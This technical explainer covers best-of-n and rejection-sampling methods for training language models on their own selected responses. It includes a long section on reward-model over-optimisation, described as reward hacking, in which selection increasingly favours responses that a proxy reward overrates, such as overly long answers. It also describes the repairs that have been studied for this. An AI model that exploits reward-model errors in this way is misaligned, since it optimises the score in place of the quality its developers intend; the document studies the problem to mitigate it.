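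The paper describes the difference between rejection sampling and PPO as one of breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws many responses per prompt from the policy as it stood at the start of the round, while PPO draws one response per prompt from a policy that is updated after every step. Repeating rejection sampling over several rounds makes this difference smaller, because its sampling policy then also changes during training.

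Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidate responses. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the responses selected from these candidates, which passes some of the 70B model's ability on to them. The paper leaves the study of this step's effect to future work and does not compare these models with small models trained on selected responses of their own.

Dong and colleagues did make that comparison, on a smaller scale. They trained GPT-Neo-2.7B on its own best responses and, separately, on the best responses from LLaMA-7B. Its average reward rose from −1.23 to 0.21 with its own responses and to 0.74 with LLaMA-7B's. Its text also became more varied with LLaMA-7B's responses. This supports Meta's choice, at least when the larger model is clearly better.

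Up to the third version, Meta selected targets only from the preceding model's responses, so RLHF-V3 learned only from samples by RLHF-V2. Rewards kept improving, but V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The researchers noticed this by reading outputs and describe it as a form of forgetting.

A likely explanation is that each new version started again from the base model and had few examples from which to relearn skills that were rare in the previous version's selected responses. For later versions, Meta added the best responses from all earlier rounds to the training set. The paper says that this considerably improved performance and solved the problem, but gives no figures.

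*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured forgetting more systematically. It applied RAFT's recipe, with 2,048 prompts and 32 candidates per round, to OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. As the reward rose, the model became steadily worse at translating French into English and at reading comprehension. Its accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

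The best remedy in their tests was to average the model's weights from before and after preference training. If θ₀ are the old weights and θ the new ones, the averaged weights are (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, with α between 0 and 1. A smaller α preserves more of the old skills but usually gives up more of the reward. For a given reward, averaging preserved more skill than nearly all the alternatives they tried, including stopping early and penalising changes to the weights.

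Lin and colleagues also mixed pretraining text back into the training data, adding up to four times as much of it as there was preference-training data. This worked better than weight averaging on reading comprehension but worse on translation and common sense. The added text was about 400 million tokens, or 0.03% of the pretraining data, so it probably contained few examples of many skills. Meta's remedy was more targeted because it reused good responses to the kind of prompts on which the model had got worse.

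### Why the name departs from statistics

In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw from a distribution p that is hard to sample directly. The statistician chooses an easier distribution q and a constant M large enough that M · q(y) is never below p(y). They then draw from q and accept each draw y with probability p(y) / (M · q(y)). The chance of drawing y and accepting it is q(y) times this probability, or p(y)/M, so the accepted draws follow p exactly.

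The language-model version of rejection sampling ranks a fixed number of candidates and always keeps the top one, even if all of them are poor. Unlike the statistical method, it has no target distribution and no random acceptance.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, bring the method closer to its statistical namesake. They choose as their target the exponentially tilted policy for a KL penalty of weight β, and sample from the supervised fine-tuned model. The ratio of the two probabilities is exp(r/β) divided by a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. That constant cancels when M is the largest such ratio, which leaves

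acceptance probability = exp((r − r_max)/β),

where r_max is the highest reward among the responses not yet accepted. The following table applies this rule to the four letters of complaint from the example above, before the method has accepted any of them.

| β | Score 1.6 | Score 1.2 | Score 0.9 | Score 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.000001 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
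| 5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The method accepts only the best response when β is very small, which is what most developers mean by rejection sampling. A very large β makes it accept almost everything, so the accepted responses look like ordinary samples. Liu and colleagues interpret β as a measure of distrust in the reward model, so a developer can use a small β if they trust the scores but should otherwise stay closer to the original policy.

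In practice the method is an approximation, because nobody knows the highest reward that any possible response could get. Liu and colleagues estimate this maximum from 64 candidates. They accept 8 of these, removing each accepted response from the pool.

Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO) arranges the 8 accepted responses into pairs instead of using them as targets for supervised fine-tuning. The reward model labels the better response in each pair, and the policy trains on the labeled pairs with a loss such as the one in DPO, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other.

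Liu and colleagues tested RSO on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, using a 770-million-parameter policy. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won against the response in the dataset. The gold reward comes from a larger reward model, and the judge is a separate language model from Google.

| Training data | Summaries, gold reward | Summaries, judge | Dialogue, gold reward | Dialogue, judge |
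|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidates only (RAFT) | 68.5 | 53.8 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| Human preference pairs (DPO) | 76.1 | 67.7 | 36.1 | 24.0 |
| Pairs of ordinary samples | 78.1 | 69.0 | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| Pairs of accepted samples (RSO) | 82.2 | 71.9 | 59.2 | 41.0 |

RSO beat RAFT by a wide margin, mostly because it trains on pairs. Training on pairs of ordinary samples beat RAFT by about 15 points in the judge's evaluation on both tasks, and the acceptance rule added only 1 to 3 more. ReST, another early method, rescales the scores and fine-tunes on every response above a fixed threshold. It did worse than RAFT on both tasks in the same tests, though Liu and colleagues ran it for only one round.

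Human raters saw a larger benefit from the acceptance rule. They compared the three methods that use pairs and chose RSO's summary 48% of the time, DPO's 21% and the one from pairs of ordinary samples 10%. On dialogue, the figures were 31%, 15% and 22%, in the same order. The raters' preference for DPO over ordinary samples on summaries contradicts the automatic scores, which put ordinary samples slightly ahead.

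Liu and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the summaries, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate. An intermediate degree of selection therefore worked best, even though they measured the win rate with the same reward model that supplied the scores.

### Keeping the worst response too

Supervised fine-tuning on only the best candidate discards the scores of the other candidates. A developer can instead keep the best and worst candidates for each prompt as a preference pair. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) call their version of this method *West-of-N*, a combination of "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N".

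Pairs avoid the problem of comparing scores across prompts. In the earlier example, the scores for the capital of Australia run from 0.9 to 2.3 and those for the proof from −2.0 to −0.6. Both gaps are 1.4, so a Bradley-Terry reward model gives each pair an 80% probability that people would prefer the higher-scoring response. A developer can therefore use one threshold to discard uncertain pairs without systematically dropping the prompts with low scores.

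Pace and colleagues used pairs of selected responses to train a better reward model, and did not train the policy at this stage. They first trained a preference model on half of the available human comparisons. For each remaining prompt, they drew 64 responses from the fine-tuned policy and used the preference model to pick the best and worst as a pair. They then trained a new reward model on an equal mixture of human comparisons and these synthetic pairs.

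The next table shows the results for Reddit summaries. Accuracy is the share of unseen human comparisons that the reward model ranks correctly. The last column gives the win rate of the reward model's best-of-64 pick against a response from the original policy, as judged by a separate model trained on human preferences.

| Reward model trained on | Accuracy (%) | Win rate of best-of-64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
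| Half the human comparisons | 70.9 | 85.2 |
| The same, plus pairs of two random candidates | 70.2 | 85.0 |
| The same, plus best and random candidate | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| The same, plus best and worst candidate | 72.5 | 90.4 |

A model can improve by learning from its own labels, largely because of how the pairs are chosen. Two random candidates are often close in quality, so the first model mislabels many of these pairs and the second model learns those mistakes. The best and worst of 64 candidates usually differ a lot, so the first model orders them correctly more often.

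Pace and colleagues prove a version of this claim. If the preference model's probabilities are never off by more than ε, and the policy can produce a pair whose order is certain, then the label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε as the number of candidates grows. If ε is 0.1, for example, at least 80% of labels would be correct.

The synthetic pairs also come from the policy that the reward model will later score, whereas human comparison datasets often contain responses from other models. This may be why the synthetic pairs helped about as much as, or more than, adding the other half of the human comparisons. The gains were smaller when the first preference model was less accurate, as with Anthropic's helpfulness data.

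The improvement carried over to reinforcement learning. Pace and colleagues used PPO to train policies against the new reward model, and these policies beat those trained against a reward model that had been trained on all the human comparisons. At the same time, other researchers used best and worst candidates to train the policy directly with DPO, without a reinforcement learning stage.

### Selection alongside reinforcement learning in recent systems

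Newer systems often alternate between selection and reinforcement learning. For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned on a large selected dataset between two rounds of reinforcement learning. *EvolveSearch* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) repeats this alternation several times for a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching the web.

EvolveSearch uses a larger language model, with 72 billion parameters, to judge whether the final answer is correct and a simple rule to check the format, so it needs no reward model trained on preferences. An attempt scores 0 if the format is wrong, 0.5 if only the format is right, and 1 if both the format and the answer are right. Zhang and colleagues keep attempts that score at least 0.7, so only those with the right format and a correct answer remain.

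Each round uses 8,000 new questions. The model first trains with a version of GRPO, making 16 attempts per question, or about 128,000 per round. Zhang and colleagues select from these attempts, so they don't need to generate more. For each question, they keep the correct attempt with the most searches. They then pool these with the picks from earlier rounds and fine-tune the original base model on the 2,000 with the most searches. The next round of reinforcement learning starts from this fine-tuned model.

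To measure the effect of selection, they also trained a model with reinforcement learning alone, on the same questions with the same settings. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four benchmarks that resemble the training questions and three that don't.

| Round | Similar questions, reinforcement learning only | Similar questions, with selection | Other questions, reinforcement learning only | Other questions, with selection |
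|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 75.1 | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| 3 | 73.8 | 76.2 | 53.2 | 53.7 |

In the first round there were no earlier attempts to select from, so the two models were nearly equal. By the third round, the model with selection was ahead by 2.4 points on similar questions, partly because the model without selection got worse after the second round. On the other questions the lead was only 0.5 points, well within the sampling error of about 1.5 points for a test of 1,129 questions. The experiment suggests that selection makes longer reinforcement learning more stable, but gives little evidence that it helps on unfamiliar questions.

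The choice of scorer also affected the gains. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment but replaced the judge with F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. On similar questions, the model improved by 0.5 points from the first round to the third with F1, and by 2.0 with the judge. They note that training on F1 tends to shorten the model's responses.

Zhu and colleagues train their recommendation system in the more traditional order, first fine-tuning it on selected reasoning and then running a single stage of GRPO. They, too, use known outcomes instead of a preference model. During reinforcement learning, the reward depends on how high the model ranks the correct product, so the model gets partial credit when it ranks the product close to the top.

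Selection can also make reinforcement learning harder by reducing the variety of responses. Because GRPO subtracts the group's average score, a group in which every response scores the same contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. If a checker marks each of 16 attempts right or wrong, a model that is right half the time almost never produces a group with identical scores. At 95% accuracy, 44% of groups are all correct, and at 99% accuracy, 85% are. A model that has learned its training prompts well from selected responses may therefore have little left to learn from the same prompts in reinforcement learning. New or harder questions avoid this, and EvolveSearch uses new ones in each round.

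Responses can also become more alike in wording. Dong and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of distinct two-word sequences in the model's test responses by the total number of two-word sequences. The ratio was 0.250 before training. After RAFT with eight candidates, it fell to 0.230 when they sampled at temperature 0.7 but rose to 0.263 at temperature 1. The final rewards were almost the same, at 2.20 and 2.14 respectively. Selection therefore doesn't have to reduce variety, and a developer who plans to run reinforcement learning afterwards has good reason to accept a slightly lower reward for more varied training data. However, the ratio measures variety across different prompts, while GRPO depends on variety among responses to the same prompt, which these experiments didn't test.

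## How selection by a reward model goes wrong, and the repairs

A reward model only approximates the quality that developers care about, so picking the highest-scoring of many responses favours those it overrates. Some scoring errors only make selection less efficient, but others make the chosen responses worse as the number of candidates grows, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking.

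### Which errors do harm

Suppose that a response's score is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 such scores averages 2.50, which is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average only half of that score comes from quality. The chosen response therefore has an average true quality of 1.25, compared with 1.77 if the scores had no error.

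Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. If quality and error are independent and normal, with averages of zero, the expected quality of a response is its score times

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

This fraction is always positive, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Errors of this kind reduce the gain from selection but never make it negative. Even if the error had nine times the variance of quality, best-of-16 would still raise quality by 0.56.

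Rare, large errors have a different effect. A reward model might score 99% of responses perfectly but rate the other 1% far above everything else, perhaps because they contain a phrase that the model has learned to score highly. Best-of-n then returns an overrated response whenever the candidates include one, which happens 15% of the time with 16 candidates and 92% with 256. The table gives the average true quality of the chosen response for normal errors and for rare overrating. In the last two columns, the overrated responses are either of average quality or two standard deviations below average.

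| n | Normal errors | Rare overrating, average responses | Rare overrating, poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.21 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 1.23 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 2.00 | 0.22 | −1.63 |

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. When errors are heavy-tailed, the top score among many candidates reflects mostly error, so the gain from selection can vanish. If the overrated responses are also bad, selection does worse than no selection. With four candidates, though, the reward model with rare errors is the better one in this example, so a developer who tests with only a few candidates would miss the problem.

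A reward model's errors can also depend on a trait of the response, such as its length. Informative answers tend to be long, so the model may learn to reward length itself, and selection then favours longer answers even when they are no more informative. Gao and colleagues also describe a case where longer answers are better throughout the preference data, but only up to a certain length. Best-of-n with many candidates picks answers longer than nearly all of those in the data, where the learned relation no longer holds. In other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

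### How gold reward rises and falls

Measuring over-optimisation directly would require people to judge responses at every value of n. Gao and colleagues instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. Finally, they used the proxy scores to select responses from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and checked the gold scores of the selected responses.

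The proxy score kept rising with n, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the original policy, using the formula given earlier. The average gain in gold score followed the law

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial gain per unit of d and β sets how quickly errors eat into it. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

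For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 148 candidates. Best-of-16 achieves 90% of the maximum gain, best-of-1,000 achieves 95%, and best-of-60,000 achieves 66%. A developer who uses a few times more candidates than the best n therefore loses little quality but wastes a lot of computation.

Gao and colleagues chose this law from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000 and found that its predictions held.

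For reinforcement learning with PPO they found a different law,

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

with its own values of α and β. Since log d grows more slowly than d, gold reward tends to peak and fall at much larger KL divergences. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for policies very close to the original.

This does not mean that reinforcement learning is safer, since it moves the policy much further in KL terms for the same change in reward. Part of the reason is that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting quality. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods by how gold score changed with proxy score, rather than with KL divergence, the two looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. That also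 weakens the claim that best-of-n is better because it achieves more reward at a given divergence.

A KL penalty during reinforcement learning didn't help either. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and Meta found the penalty useful for Llama 2.

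Larger proxies were more robust. The coefficients of the best-of-n law changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, and the shortfall in α to errors like the normal errors described above.

More preference data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

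Policy size made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows how noisy the process is for a single prompt. From 10 candidates, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of debris, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an explanation of potholes, which scored 0.55.

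The gold model therefore scored the pothole answer above the sponge, which is the usual solution. The gold model only approximates people's judgement, and the experiment does not measure this additional error. Both models came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may share mistakes. If so, the gold score would understate the over-optimisation that people would see.

### How preference data limit the gain

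Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large collection of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given response relevant with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and may move the policy by at most K nats of KL divergence. The average gain in true reward is then at most

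σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit from K is σ√(2K), the familiar one for normally distributed rewards. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so a developer can at best find the top one among those 2pM.

If p is 0.01 and M is 100,000, the data allow a gain of at most 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit only to 4.5σ, so more preference data help, but with steeply diminishing returns.

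Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies that achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of the bound when K and the number of relevant comparisons are large. The law keeps the same form when preferences are noisy, meaning that people sometimes choose the worse response.

The theory explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it falls. In the theory, the proxy score is the average true reward given the data, so a response gets an average score if the data contain no information about it. Selecting more strictly for a high score of this kind can never reduce expected quality. Real reward models extrapolate and sometimes give very high scores to unfamiliar responses, which several of the repairs below are meant to correct.

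To test the law, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts that people had given chatbots, generated 600 responses to each and paired them up, which gave 300,000 comparisons. The proxies' training sets ranged from 600 comparisons to all 300,000. For each proxy, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

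The peak gain followed a + b√(log M) closely. The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the preferred response was always the one with the higher gold score, and 95% to 96% when noise changed a third of the labels. The pattern was the same when an approximation of the tilted policy replaced best-of-n.

The evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence that it follows √(log M). For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to √M explained only 80% of the variation. Without noise, √(log M) explained 99.2% for that proxy and log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. The tests did favour √(log M) for the two larger proxies. Each fit is based on ten proxies. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more varied prompts.

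Aouad and colleagues recommend choosing n so that the KL divergence is about log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. Best-of-n has a divergence of roughly log n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to M. A developer who collects ten times as much preference data can use about ten times as many candidates before over-optimisation becomes a concern. Nobody knows p for a real reward model, so a developer still has to find the starting value of n by experiment.

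### What accuracy on pairs predicts

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on benchmark pairs. This can be misleading for selection, because accuracy averages over typical responses, while best-of-n depends on the responses with the highest scores. In the example at the start, the reward model with normal errors ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, and the one that overrates a few average responses ranks 99% correctly. Yet at n = 256, the first improves quality by 2.00 and the second by only 0.22.

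Real reward models show smaller mismatches. Pace and colleagues found that adding training pairs of a best and a random candidate slightly lowered a reward model's accuracy but raised the win rate of its best-of-64 picks. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxy reward models with the same loss on unseen pairs would be equally robust, whatever their size and training data, but found only weak evidence for this at n = 1,000.

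A more direct check is to have people rate a batch of candidates from the developer's own policy, then use the weighted average described earlier to estimate the quality of the picks at several values of n. This tests the reward model on the responses it will have to rank and shows whether quality has begun to fall.

### The dispute over whether best-of-n is optimal

Pair accuracy does give a guarantee if it is high enough. Let ε be the share of pairs from the original policy that the reward model ranks differently from true quality. Sriraman and Block compare best-of-n with any other policy that a developer might want to match. They prove that its win rate falls short by at most a constant times

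n · ε · log(1/ε) + (a term for responses that are too rare to find).

The first term grows with n because selection can multiply the share of overrated responses by up to n. The second term shrinks as n grows because a larger sample includes more of the rare responses that the other policy returns often. The best n balances the two terms.

If ε is 0.001 and n is 16, the first term is 0.11. But if ε is 0.25, the term is already above 1 at n = 4, and the bound then guarantees nothing, because a win rate can't fall short by more than 1. Reward models often disagree with people on a quarter of pairs, although part of that is disagreement among people. The bound covers the worst case, in which the errors fall on exactly the responses that selection will pick. With normal errors, ε is also 0.25, yet quality keeps improving as n grows.

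Sriraman and Block's optimality result also concerns this worst case, in which no other method that only draws and scores candidates can do much better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Huang, Block and colleagues reached the less favourable verdict for expected true reward in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). Sriraman and Block say that paper proposes an alternative that penalises the selection policy's chi-squared divergence, which rises more sharply than KL divergence when a policy makes rare responses much more likely.

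A reward model's errors can lower average reward a lot but win rate only a little. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a true reward of 100 and all others have rewards between 0 and 1. The reward model wrongly gives the exceptional responses the lowest score but ranks the rest correctly. An ideal policy that always produced an exceptional response would have an average reward of 100, while best-of-16 stays below 1. But best-of-16 wins 94% of comparisons with ordinary samples, only about 6 percentage points less than the ideal policy.

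In this example, the reward model's average squared error is at least about 10, almost all of it from the exceptional responses, but the reward model misorders only 0.2% of pairs. The two papers' theorems do not contradict each other because they start from these two different measures of error.

Expected reward is the better goal if a few excellent responses are worth far more than many good ones and someone can measure how much more. For questions with right or wrong answers, the two goals are the same, and both papers find that best-of-n is optimal when n is chosen well.

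The practical evidence mostly favours plain best-of-n. Sriraman and Block note that with a well-chosen n it usually matched or beat the chi-squared method in either quality or computation. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call that method too conservative, because it also holds back good responses that are slightly unusual. Block is an author of all three papers, so the changing conclusions come from one line of research rather than from rival groups.

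Independent tests are scarce. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tried the chi-squared method with 64 candidates, where the original paper used 8,192, and got a low win rate. They left it out of their comparison because it would probably have performed better with more candidates.

### Picking at random from the top

Even if best-of-n is optimal at the right n, it gets worse when n is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that avoids this problem by drawing n candidates and returning a random one from the top n/M, for a fixed M. With 256 candidates and M = 16, it picks at random from the 16 highest-scoring ones.

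As N grows, this method approaches sampling from the highest-scoring 1/M of the policy's responses. No response becomes much more than M times as likely as it was under the original policy, so drawing more candidates no longer amplifies the reward model's errors. The resulting policy is the same as if we sampled until a response's score reached a threshold, but here the threshold comes from ranking responses to the same prompt, so scores need not be comparable across prompts.

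When the reward model overrates 1% of responses and those responses are of average quality, best-of-n with 256 candidates returns an overrated response 92% of the time and gains 0.22. Choosing at random from the 16 highest-scoring candidates returns an overrated response 16% of the time and gains about 1.7. Best-of-16 gains less, 1.50, but uses one-sixteenth of the computation.

With normally distributed errors, however, choosing at random from the top candidates gives up part of the gain from best-of-256. The developer still has to choose M, which is about as hard as choosing n. Sriraman and Block themselves expect best-of-n to remain the usual method unless a developer needs to ensure that quality doesn't fall as candidates are added.

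### New preference data and ensembles

Another option is to improve the scores. Developers can collect preferences on responses from the latest policy and train a new reward model before selecting further, as Meta did between versions of Llama 2. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If a policy moves a total distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the final gold reward rises by

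β · d · log k.

Each doubling of the number of stages therefore adds the same amount, 0.69βd. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, and it breaks down when the stages become very short. In this formula, new data reduce only the damage from unfamiliar responses, not the waste from ordinary random errors.

Developers can also combine several reward models in an ensemble, for instance by averaging their scores. If their errors are independent, these partly cancel out. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, work out how much correlated errors reduce this benefit. They consider questions with two possible answers, where each of m scorers favours the right answer by 1 on average, with variance σ² and correlation η between any two scorers. The combined score picks the right answer with probability

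Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1))))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z.

With σ² = 1, a single scorer is right 84% of the time. Four scorers together are right 98% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more scorers never raises accuracy above 92%.

Reward models that learn from the same preferences are likely to share errors, such as overrating long answers, and averaging their scores doesn't remove an error they all make. Eisenstein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (2023). An ensemble should be more useful when its reward models are built from different base models or trained on different preference data.

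Wang and colleagues also let the reward models have different weights. They adjust the weights on a small set of calibration prompts for which they can measure true quality, such as maths problems with known answers. A reward model that tends to prefer wrong answers can get a negative weight. They report that this weighting made selection more robust on visual questions and maths problems. For open-ended responses, the method needs human ratings as a reliable measure of quality on the calibration prompts.

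### Pessimistic reward models

Pessimism means giving a response a low score when the data do not show that it is good. Xu and colleagues build this into the reward model with an extra stage of training called PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning). The current reward model picks the best of n candidates for each prompt. Training then lowers

(average score of its picks − average score of reference responses) + β · (loss on the preference data),

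where the reference responses come from a policy trained to imitate the dataset.

The first part pushes down the scores of the responses that the reward model currently rates highest. The second part counteracts this when the human comparisons support those high scores. Overrated responses without that support lose their advantage, and the process repeats with the responses that now score highest.

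Xu and colleagues tested PET on summaries of Reddit posts, using a policy and a reward model with 1 billion parameters each. A separate language model compared the chosen summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the chosen summaries won.

| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 34.2 |
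| Pessimistic | 38.2 | 36.6 | 39.2 | 36.8 |

The paper's caption attributes these figures to IMDB, a dataset of film reviews. This is probably a mistake, because elsewhere the paper reports the same figures for n = 64 as results on summaries.

The pessimistic reward model had a higher win rate at every n, but its lead shrank from 9.8 points at n = 16 to 2.6 at n = 128. These results suggest that PET improved the ranking even among a few candidates. They don't show that PET prevented a decline, because the ordinary reward model was still improving at 128 candidates.

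The protection is clearer in reinforcement learning. On summaries, a policy trained with PPO and no KL penalty won only 7.2% of comparisons when it used the ordinary reward model, but 40.8% when it used PET's pessimistic one. Ordinary PPO with a KL penalty reached 40.2%, so PET mainly replaced the penalty and barely improved on it. The advantage was larger when the task was to continue a film review in a positive tone, where PPO with PET scored 98.3% and ordinary PPO with a penalty scored 91.8%.

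### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty from its score. Their method, called caution, trains a second, smaller network on typical responses from the policy. This network learns to predict the activations in one of the reward model's internal layers. It predicts them well for responses like those it has seen and poorly for unusual ones, so its squared error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The adjusted score is

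reward − λ · (prediction error),

and the system picks the candidate with the highest adjusted score. Training the second network needs prompts and sampled responses but no human preferences.

They tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH-500 (harder maths problems) and BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). They trained the second network only on GSM8K responses. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent at its best n and at n = 512.

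| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best n | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward with caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The reward model's accuracy fell at large n on all three benchmarks and almost collapsed on BigBench-Hard. On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the fall and also raised the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best, so caution limits the damage from a bad reward model but does not make the model accurate.

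The results depend on what the second network predicts and on its size. When Yu and colleagues had it predict the outputs of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% when it predicted the reward model's activations. A larger predictor also did slightly worse than a small one, probably because it predicted the activations well even for unusual responses.

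Part of the gain may come from formatting, because the prompts specified a format for the final answer. The reward model ranked one long, wrong answer without that format first among 1,000 candidates, and caution moved it down to 996th. For another question, caution moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Familiar responses mostly follow the required format, so caution can favour them even if it doesn't detect correct reasoning.

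These tests all use questions with known answers. In open-ended writing, an unusual response may be the best one, and a penalty on unfamiliarity would count against it. Using caution to choose training data could also make responses more uniform, although Yu and colleagues did not test this.

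## Selecting responses with BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU and ROUGE make different errors from reward models. They count the wording a response shares with a reference, so they can give a high score to a response that uses nearly all the same words but means the opposite.

### How BLEU works

Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) in 2002 to evaluate translation systems quickly. It compares n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. "Take these two drugs" contains four 1-grams, three 2-grams, two 3-grams and one 4-gram. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU calculates the candidate's precision, the share of its n-grams that also occur in the reference.

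BLEU clips the credit for each n-gram at the number of times it occurs in the reference, so that a candidate cannot get a high score just by repeating a matching word. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, the candidate is the word "the" seven times and the reference is "The cat is on the mat." Without clipping, the precision would be 7/7, because all seven words occur in the reference. "The" occurs there only twice, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

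Let p₁ to p₄ be the clipped precisions, c the number of words in the candidate and r the number in the reference. Then

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4),

where the brevity penalty BP is 1 if c is at least r, and exp(1 − r/c) if the candidate is shorter.

The fourth root of the product is a geometric mean, and a single low value pulls it down sharply. Precisions of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.48 but a geometric mean of 0.36. A candidate with the right words in a scrambled order has a high p₁ and low values for the longer n-grams, so it scores poorly.

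The brevity penalty is necessary because a short fragment of the reference can have high precision. If the reference is "No, you should not take these two drugs together", the candidate "these two drugs together" has perfect precision for every n. The candidate has four words and the reference has nine, so the penalty reduces the score to exp(1 − 9/4), or 0.29. Long candidates need no separate penalty, because extra words already lower the precision.

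BLEU can use several references for the same text. It then credits each n-gram up to its highest count in any single reference, and r is the length of the reference closest in length to the candidate. Because there can be several references, BLEU uses a length penalty instead of recall, which is the share of the references' words that the candidate covers. A candidate that included every reference's wording would have the highest recall, but a good translation uses only one of the possible wordings.

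### How ROUGE works

Lin published ROUGE in 2004 for evaluating summaries, where leaving out content is a common fault. ROUGE-N is the number of matching n-grams, clipped as in BLEU, divided by the number of n-grams in the reference. It was originally a measure of recall (R), but most software also reports precision (P) and the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R).

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this list has L words, precision is L/c, recall is L/r and

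F1 = 2L / (c + r).

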